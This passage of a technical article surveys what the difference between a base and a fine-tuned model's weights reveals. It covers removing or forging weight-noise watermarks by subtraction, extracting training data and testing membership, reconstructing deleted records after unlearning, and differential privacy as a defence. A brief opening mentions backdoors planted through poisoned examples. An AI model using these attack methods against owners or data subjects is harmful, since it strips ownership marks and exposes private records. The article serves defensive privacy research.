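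The proof also covers only rules that enter the model through the labels. It doesn't cover rules added by editing the weights directly or tampering with the random numbers, and an auditor who receives a finished model may not know how a rule got in. Khilar's results fit Kaneko's argument, since all those backdoors came from poisoned examples. Khilar's method also went further by finding trigger words without any labelled examples.

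### Ownership marks made of random noise

An owner can hide a mark in a model by adding small random numbers to some of its weights and keeping a list of those numbers as a secret key. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for models whose weights anyone can download. The method adds a random number to each vocabulary token's bias in the last layer. Tokens with a positive number become slightly more likely, and tokens with a negative number slightly less likely.

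The owner has two ways to test for this mark. If the owner has the suspect model's weights, they subtract the original biases, multiply each difference by the matching number in the key and add up the results. The total is large if the mark is there and close to zero on average for an unrelated model. If the owner has only text, they add up the key's numbers for each distinct token in the text. Marked text tends to give a higher total, and about 300 tokens were enough to detect the mark in experiments.

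Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, put the noise in a single matrix inside the network. If θ stands for the original values of that matrix and ξ for the secret noise, the marked values are θ + ξ. To test a text, the owner calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the text's log-probability. These rates of change form a gradient g, and the owner computes

ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖),

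where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the matrix has only two weights, the noise is (0.02, −0.01), σ is 0.01 and the gradient is (3, −4). Then ξ · g = 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10, and σ‖g‖ = 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, so ψ = 2.

For any text that is independent of the key, ψ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it reaches 2 or more by chance only 2.3% of the time. This holds for text by people or by other models, because a random Gaussian vector has the same spread in every direction, including the direction of g. An owner who wants fewer false accusations can set a higher threshold.

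Block and colleagues' proof that the test can recognise marked text is less general, because it relies on simplifying assumptions, one of which treats the model as roughly linear for small amounts of noise. Longer and less predictable texts are easier to recognise. The researchers also found their mark somewhat harder to detect than one left by an older method that changes how a model picks tokens, but their mark harmed text quality much less.

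*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares its own method with GaussMark on LLaDA-8B, a model that doesn't write strictly from left to right. It reports that GaussMark was harder to detect at the same text quality and that testing for it took a prohibitive amount of computation. Block and colleagues describe their GaussMark test as fast, since it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model. The comparison used an adapted test, so the extra computation may come from the adaptation.

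### What the unmarked weights give away

Christ and colleagues prove that an attacker can't remove their mark without damaging the model, provided the attacker doesn't know the original weights. In the proof, the attacker's best guess at the original weights is the marked model's weights, and the original weights are equally likely to lie in any direction from them.

Removing the mark with random changes takes a very large change to the biases, because in n dimensions a random step of length L typically moves only about L/√n along any chosen direction. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, √n is about 224, so the attacker would need a change roughly 224 times the size of the mark, which would ruin the text. The strongest attack the researchers tried reduced detection to 50% only when text quality had fallen to 0 out of 100.

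An attacker who has the original weights can do the whole job with one subtraction. Take a vocabulary of four tokens, with biases in hundredths:

```
  marked biases       23   −12     6    −4
  original biases     20   −10     5     0
  difference           3    −2     1    −4
```

The last row is the owner's secret key. The owner's test gives 3² + (−2)² + 1² + (−4)² = 30 on the marked model and 0 if the attacker restores the original biases. The model loses no quality, because restoring the biases returns it to exactly what it was before the owner marked it.

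Christ and colleagues tested their mark on OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, whose original weights are public. A real attacker on these two models could have used those weights instead of the attacks the researchers tried, so the experiments show how the mark would hold up if the originals were secret. An attacker wouldn't even need a copy of the original if the model normally has no biases in its last layer, as in softmax(W · g(p)), because the original values are then all zero and the marked biases are the key.

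GaussMark has the same weakness, since (θ + ξ) − θ = ξ. An attacker needs both sets of weights, so this doesn't matter while the owner keeps the marked model on a server. An attacker who has both can remove the noise and also undermine the test. The bell curve applies only to text that is independent of the key ξ, so someone who knows ξ could write text that the test wrongly identifies as marked.

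Many owners will fine-tune a public base first and mark the result. Subtracting the base then gives ΔW + ξ, and how well this hides the mark depends on how much the fine-tuning changed the same weights. Suppose it had changed the four biases by 1, 0, −1 and 2. The difference from the base would be (4, −2, 0, −2), which has a cosine of 0.89 with the key. The attacker could still erase the mark by restoring the base's biases, but would lose that part of the fine-tuning. If the owner applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, the fine-tuning did not change the biases, and subtraction gives the exact key again. The noise should therefore go into weights that fine-tuning has changed a lot, and the owner must never release the version from just before the marking.

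The newer mark in *OpenStamp* (2026) is an offset added to the matrix that produces the logits, so someone with the original matrix could presumably subtract it too. The paper reports better resistance to paraphrasing and further fine-tuning than earlier methods, but neither of those attacks uses the unmarked weights.

An owner could avoid the problem by never having an unmarked version. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using their backdoor as proof of ownership. The trainer draws the random first layer together with the secret vector, so there is no clean copy for an attacker to subtract. To prove ownership, the trainer reveals the vector, and anyone can check that the model gives almost identical outputs for that vector and for an input of all zeros. Nobody else can efficiently find a vector that does this. Revealing the vector gives the secret away, but the researchers also describe a cryptographic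 way to prove knowledge of it without showing it. The method works only for networks with the required random first layer, so it doesn't help someone who wants to mark a fine-tuned version of an existing language model.

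## Does the difference expose the training data?

A company that fine-tunes a public model on its customers' emails wants the model to learn the style of the emails without their contents, but the model may learn some of both. Someone with access to the fine-tuned model and its base model can look for text that fine-tuning made unusually likely. This can reveal whether a particular email was in the training data, and sometimes what it said.

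### Why the base model helps

A fine-tuned model gives high probabilities to sentences from its fine-tuning data, but also to any common phrase, so a high probability alone is weak evidence that a sentence was in that data. The base model's probability for the same sentence shows how likely it was before fine-tuning, and the difference between the two is mostly the effect of the fine-tuning data.

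Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, measured this with a differential score. For a sentence made of the tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, the score is

Σᵢ [ P_after(tᵢ | earlier tokens) − P_before(tᵢ | earlier tokens) ],

which is the total increase in the probabilities of its tokens. Here is an invented example with one common sentence and one private one:

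| Sentence | Token probabilities, base | Token probabilities, fine-tuned | Differential score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thank you very much | 0.30, 0.90, 0.40, 0.95 | 0.31, 0.90, 0.42, 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Novak owes Ines money | 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.10 | 0.002, 0.201, 0.301, 0.80 | 1.20 |

Multiplying the probabilities in each row shows that the fine-tuned model still assigns the thank-you more than 1,000 times the probability of the sentence about the debt. The private sentence stands out only when compared with the base model. The researchers also used a relative version, which divides each increase by the base model's probability. It gives 0.08 for the thank-you and 508 for the sentence about the debt, and they found that it was less affected by random differences between training runs.

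An attacker can search for training sentences without having one in mind. The researchers' search scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible first word, extends the best candidates with every possible next token, keeps the best of those, and repeats. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word sequences, and this search examines only a tiny fraction of them.

To test it, the researchers planted invented five-word phrases in the training data, such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices". The search could recover a phrase of rare words even when the planted words made up only about one in a million training words. In a more realistic test, they added messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics to a large collection of Reddit comments. Given only the word "Turkey", the search returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. The messages contained this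 phrase six times. When the same search used only the updated model, the phrase wasn't in the top 10,000 results.

Other phrases were much harder to find. "Israel sealed off the occupied lands" appeared twice in the messages, but even when the researchers supplied every word except the last, the correct phrase ranked third. The search also returned phrases that weren't in the messages, including "Partition of northern Israel". These phrases reveal what people were discussing, as lists of tokens from model comparisons can, but an attacker would be wrong to treat them as quotations.

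The models in these tests were tiny by current standards, and the attacker could see the probability of every token from both versions. Hiding all but the updated model's top few tokens made the attack's results less specific to the private data. Training further on public text after the private stage and releasing only the final version cut the differential score for one planted phrase from 3.27 to 0.26, out of a possible 5.

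*Updates-Leak* (2019) used the same before-and-after comparison on models that sort inputs into classes. The attackers trained a second network to take the change in a model's outputs and either reconstruct the data behind the update or estimate how many of its examples belonged to each class. Unlike the differential score, this attack required similar data to train the second network on.

### Testing whether a record was in the data

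For membership inference, the attacker must already have the record in question, such as a patient's file. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the base model helps such an attacker. In the paper's scenario, a developer fine-tunes a well-known public model with LoRA on private data and publishes the result. The attacker has the weights of both models, but doesn't know the training settings or even what kind of data the developer used. Finding the base model is easy, because a LoRA adapter doesn't work without it and the adapter's description usually names it.

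The simplest attack uses the loss, which is the average of −log P over a text's tokens. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so a low loss suggests membership. The version with the base measures how far the loss fell during fine-tuning. Other attacks use different signals:

- Min-K% looks only at the least likely tokens in the text, since a model that has seen the text should find few of its words surprising.
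- Min-K%++ also compares each of these tokens with the alternatives the model considered at that point.
- The neighbourhood attack compares the loss on the text with the loss on slightly reworded copies.
- MoPe adds random noise to the weights and records how much the loss rises.

The researchers ran each of these attacks on the fine-tuned model alone, then again with the base model's result as a reference. They report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Each model had trained for three passes over 8,000 to 10,000 examples, and each test used 512 records from the training data and 512 from outside it. The table gives the best AUC without the base model, then the best with it.

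| Model | News topics (AG News) | Chat conversations (OAsst) | Medical exam questions (MedQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.581 → 0.603 | 0.540 → 0.546 | 0.569 → 0.592 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.682 → 0.721 | 0.599 → 0.643 | 0.633 → 0.686 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.735 → 0.765 | 0.687 → 0.721 | 0.689 → 0.775 |

The gains for Pythia and Llama are fairly consistent. GPT-2's gain on the chat data is too small to mean anything with so few records. For some attacks, the base model made a larger difference than the table shows. For Llama on the chat data, the neighbourhood attack scored 0.500 alone, no better than guessing, and 0.646 with the base model. In a few cases the base model made an attack slightly worse, so Ran and colleagues overstate their result when they call the improvement consistent.

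An AUC of 0.775 indicates a real leak, but it is rarely enough to establish whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of outside records would catch about 28% of training records. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidate records, of which 100 were in the training data. The attack would flag about 28 of those and 495 others, so about one flagged record in 19 would be a training record. A flag is stronger evidence if the attacker already has good reason to suspect that the record was in the training data.

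Longer training makes membership much easier to detect. After ten passes over the data, the best AUC came close to 1 for some models, because they had begun to memorise their examples. By then, the best attacks on the chat data that used only the fine-tuned model had overtaken those that also used the base model. Most developers would stop earlier, since performance on new text also gets worse.

The attacks need the loss on text the attacker chooses, so they don't work on most commercial services. Ran and colleagues note that neither OpenAI's service nor Hugging Face's returned this loss.

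### Cheap ways to reduce the leak

Ran and colleagues tried several changes to the training of Llama 2-7B. One was dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons or connections at each training step so that the model can't rely too heavily on any of them. Another was weight decay, which penalises large weights. They also left the adapter out of two kinds of feedforward matrix, "up" and "gate", after finding that adapters on these matrices leaked the most. All scores are the best AUC with the base model as reference.

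| Training | AG News | OAsst | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (5% dropout) | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| Strongest weight decay | 0.766 | 0.721 | 0.777 |
| 95% dropout | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.691 |
| No adapter on "up" and "gate" | 0.620 | 0.628 | 0.654 |

Weight decay had no effect. Dropout of 95% left the loss on new AG News examples unchanged at 1.098 and raised it only from 0.950 to 0.959 on MedQA. Leaving out the two kinds of matrix also reduced performance only slightly on news and chat, but somewhat more on the medical questions. A developer who publishes an adapter therefore has good reason to use heavy dropout, although an attack designed to handle dropout might do better than these attacks.

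Training fewer parameters may help too. IA³, which rescales activations, trained 1.5 million parameters here, compared with 10 million for LoRA. The best AUC for IA³ on AG News was 0.551. Such a method may also learn less from the data.

### Finding substitutes for the training data

An attacker without candidate records has to reconstruct the data from the weights. For language models this is difficult, because text consists of separate tokens, and the attacker can't adjust a sentence gradually until it produces the right weight change. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, avoid the problem by choosing texts from a large public collection instead of writing new ones. Their method, SELECT, needs the weights of both models and some knowledge of how the developer trained:

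1. Collect public texts and, for a classification task, let the fine-tuned model label them.
2. For each text, calculate how training on it would change the last layer of the base model, and compress the result to 4,096 numbers.
3. Choose texts one at a time so that their combined effect points in the same direction as ΔW.

The method also repeats the calculation at points between the base and the fine-tuned weights, because a text's effect changes during training.

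Choosing texts by how well each one matches ΔW works badly. Suppose ΔW points along (1, 1), and three texts would move the weights by (2, 0), (2, 0.1) and (0, 1.5). The first two have the largest components along ΔW, but together they give (4, 0.1), whose cosine with ΔW is only 0.72. The first and third give (2, 1.5), with a cosine of 0.99. In the experiments, choosing the best individual matches did worse than choosing at random, because it returned many near-duplicates. The paper's printed formula doesn't fully explain how SELECT avoids this, since it adds up the individual matches, and the same near-duplicates would maximise that sum. The code presumably compares directions in some other way.

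To test the method, the researchers chose 1,000 texts from a pool of 10,000 and trained a new copy of the base model on them. The original models had trained on 10,000 examples. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better.

| Task | Random texts | Texts chosen by SELECT | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News), accuracy | 65.6 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBPedia), accuracy | 40.2 | 59.9 | 88.0 |
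| Film reviews (IMDB), accuracy | 55.2 | 63.8 | 80.9 |
| Web text, Llama 3.2-3B, perplexity | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Web text, Llama 3.2-1B, perplexity | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

SELECT beat random choice on every task, so ΔW contains usable information about the data. However, part of the success on the classification tasks comes from the labels, which the fine-tuned model supplied. Even random texts with these labels produced a news classifier with 65.6% accuracy, so the method partly copies the model through its answers. On the smaller Llama model, choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity gave 2.63, almost as good as SELECT's 2.61. The researchers also used a validation set to decide when to stop training, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

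The chosen texts were useful for training but not much like the originals. Morris and colleagues turned every text into a vector and calculated how far the vectors of the chosen texts would have to move to match those of the originals. For AG News, this distance was 1.07 with SELECT and 1.11 with random texts. Replacing all the chosen texts with real training examples lowered it to 0.685. For the Llama models, the choice of method made almost no difference. Morris and colleagues attributed this to the similarity of the pool and the training data, though the paper is inconsistent about which of two datasets was the pool and which was the training data.

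The attacker also needs a suitable pool. The news classifier reached 79.2% with a pool of Wikipedia passages but only 36.3% with one of film reviews.

SELECT can find the original training examples only if they are already in the pool, as they might be if a developer trained on public web pages. Morris and colleagues varied the originals' share of the pool from about 10% to 90%, and SELECT's choices came closer to the training data as the share rose. Random choice would also find more originals as their share rose, so this result alone doesn't show how reliably SELECT picks them out. An author who suspects that a developer used their articles would learn more from testing whether those articles were in the training data.

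### How many examples did the developer use?

An attacker who has found six training images needs to know how many there were to decide whether to keep looking. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) estimates the number from the singular values of LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion. With the same number of training steps, an adapter trained on fewer images tends to have larger singular values. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, since the model sees each image more often.

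One study estimated how many images an adapter had been trained on by comparing it with adapters trained on image sets of known size. For each layer, it found the known adapter with the closest singular values and recorded the size of that adapter's training set. The final estimate was the size recorded for the most layers.

| Possible numbers of images | Correct | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 69.3% | 0.36 images |
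| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 86.1% | 1.48 images |
| 1, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 91.9% | 41.8 images |

Accuracy rises down the table because the possible dataset sizes are further apart. The method can only choose from sizes it has seen, so it would label a set of 300 images as 100, 500 or another size on the list. It worked best when the known adapters had the same training settings as the unknown one. Flipping some of the images during training, a common way to add variety, cut the accuracy in the middle row to 59.7%. Salama and colleagues suggest that a stock photo agency could use these estimates for billing, but a customer could lower the bill by flipping the photos.

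### When deletion exposes a record

European privacy law gives people the right to have a company erase their data, and the safest way to remove a record from a model is to retrain the model without it. If outsiders have both versions, the difference between them shows the effect of only that person's data. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues pointed out that honouring a deletion request could therefore expose the data it was meant to protect. Old versions are hard to withdraw because some people will have kept copies.

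In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024), an attacker recovers the deleted record from linear regression, one of the simplest models there is. Linear regression predicts an outcome as x · β, where x lists a record's features and β the weights. Let X be the table of all training records, Y their outcomes, and C the matrix XᵀX, plus a constant on the diagonal if the developer penalises large weights. The weights before deletion satisfy

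Cβ⁺ = XᵀY.

Deleting the record x with outcome y takes its contribution out of both sides:

(C − xxᵀ)β⁻ = XᵀY − xy.

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − x · β⁻) x.

The bracket is a single number, the new model's error on the deleted record. Multiplying the weight change by C therefore gives the deleted record times that number. Most models include a constant feature that equals 1 for every record, so dividing the result by its entry for that feature gives the record.

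Take three records with one feature each, 0, 2 and 4, and outcomes 0, 2 and 10. The best line through all three is 2.5x − 1. After the third person asks for deletion, the best line is x, so the weights have changed by 1.5 and −1. Multiplying by C gives

```
  [ 20  6 ]     [ 1.5 ]     [ 24 ]
  [  6  3 ]  ×  [ −1  ]  =  [  6 ]
```

The deleted record's feature is 24/6 = 4. The new model predicts 4 for this record, with an error of 6, so the outcome was 10. If the error had been zero, deleting the record would not have changed the weights and nothing would have leaked. People whose records fit the general pattern poorly are therefore the most exposed.

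The attacker usually doesn't know C, but can estimate it from public data of the same kind. Only the proportions matter for recovering the features. If the attacker estimated the top left entry as 21 instead of 20, they would get 25.5/6 = 4.25 instead of 4.

Simple models are fairly safe when an attacker has only one version. Bertran and colleagues found that a standard membership attack on a linear model of people's incomes did little better than guessing. Given the versions from before and after a deletion, they could reconstruct recognisable pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects from simple image classifiers. Their reconstructions were closer to the deleted images than those from two comparison methods in all nine combinations of dataset and model. The developer had retrained each model from scratch, so the leak didn't come from incomplete deletion.

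The attack also applies to the common practice of fine-tuning only a new last layer on top of a fixed public model. The attacker first recovers the activation that the deleted record produced, then searches for an input that produces it. For other models, the weight change approximates the deleted record's gradient, which can still reveal a good deal about the record.

All these tests deleted one record at a time. If a developer deletes several at once, the same algebra gives a weighted sum of the records, which is much harder to interpret. Handling deletion requests in batches should therefore help protect the records, although the researchers didn't test this.

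### Deletion from language models

The algebra isn't practical for a large language model, where the equivalent of C would have billions of rows and columns. Attackers can instead compare the two versions' outputs. In *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025), the attacker has either the weights of both versions or logits saved before the deletion. The attack uses the difference between the versions to guide generated text towards what the developer removed, and filters the candidate tokens. It closely resembles Goodfire's amplification of logit differences, but targets particular passages instead of behaviours.

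The researchers tested the attack on three standard unlearning benchmarks, MUSE, TOFU and WMDP, and report that it extracted data significantly more successfully than baseline methods. The tests used exact unlearning, which produces the model that training without the deleted data would have produced. Better deletion wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the old model still contains the information and the new one helps the attacker locate it.

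*CRFU* (2025) describes attackers who see only a service's answers before and after a deletion. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) draws on earlier attacks to argue that a single version of the model can also reveal a deletion. If the model refuses to discuss one person, or assigns a very low probability to an ordinary sentence about them, an outsider can guess that the developer removed something.

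To prove that a company deleted a record, auditors want a clear gap between the probabilities that the old and new versions of the model assign to it. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* points out that a gap large enough to prove deletion also shows any user who can see it that the record was in the training data. The company could show the comparison to a trusted auditor without giving users access to both versions, but this does not help once the old weights are public.

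### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record, whatever method they use. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce many different models. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any set of resulting models by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance, δ. The factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1, and 22,000 for ε = 10.

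The developer limits how far each record can move the weights and adds random noise. For example, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so with a limit of 1 the developer shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The developer then adds it to the other records' gradients and adds enough noise to hide any single record's contribution.

An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the data can become at most 73% sure if ε = 1, ignoring δ. With ε = 10 the limit is 99.995%, which guarantees almost nothing. Real attacks may still fall far short of the limit, as Ran and colleagues found with Llama 2-7B. Each table cell gives the best AUC with the base model as reference, followed by the loss on new examples.

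| ε | AG News | OAsst | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.765, loss 1.098 | 0.721, loss 1.041 | 0.775, loss 0.950 |
| 10 | 0.539, loss 1.223 | 0.525, loss 1.080 | 0.520, loss 1.090 |
| 1 | 0.527, loss 1.256 | 0.506, loss 1.093 | 0.506, loss 1.134 |
| 0.1 | 0.531, loss 1.969 | 0.510, loss 1.255 | 0.516, loss 1.473 |

Even the weakest differential privacy setting brought every attack close to random guessing. The paper calls the second number in each cell perplexity, but its formula gives the average loss, and a true perplexity can't be below 1. After conversion, perplexity at ε = 10 was about 4% higher on the chat data, 13% on news and 15% on the medical questions. Training also took 7 to 31 times as long. Ran and colleagues conclude that this makes differential privacy impractical. That seems too sweeping, because a hospital or a bank might accept a somewhat worse model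 and longer training. Developers with less sensitive data would probably prefer dropout.

Differential privacy hurt performance much more in Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' tests on small models trained from scratch. Their model predicted the next word correctly about 23% of the time without differential privacy, but only 13.3% of the time at ε = 111 and 11.9% at ε = 5. With differential privacy, it had learned little more than which words are common. A developer who starts from a public base model has an advantage because that model has already learned the language and only the new data needs protection.

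The guarantee also weakens when several records belong together. If ten records come from the same person, a method with ε = 1 for each record only guarantees ε = 10 for the person. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that protecting the whole fine-tuning dataset as one group would leave the fine-tuned model hardly any better than the base. The model couldn't learn much from data whose presence nobody can detect. A useful private model therefore still reveals what its records have in common. If thousands of them are about kidney disease, leaving one out barely changes the model, but an observer can still find the subject by comparing the model with its base.
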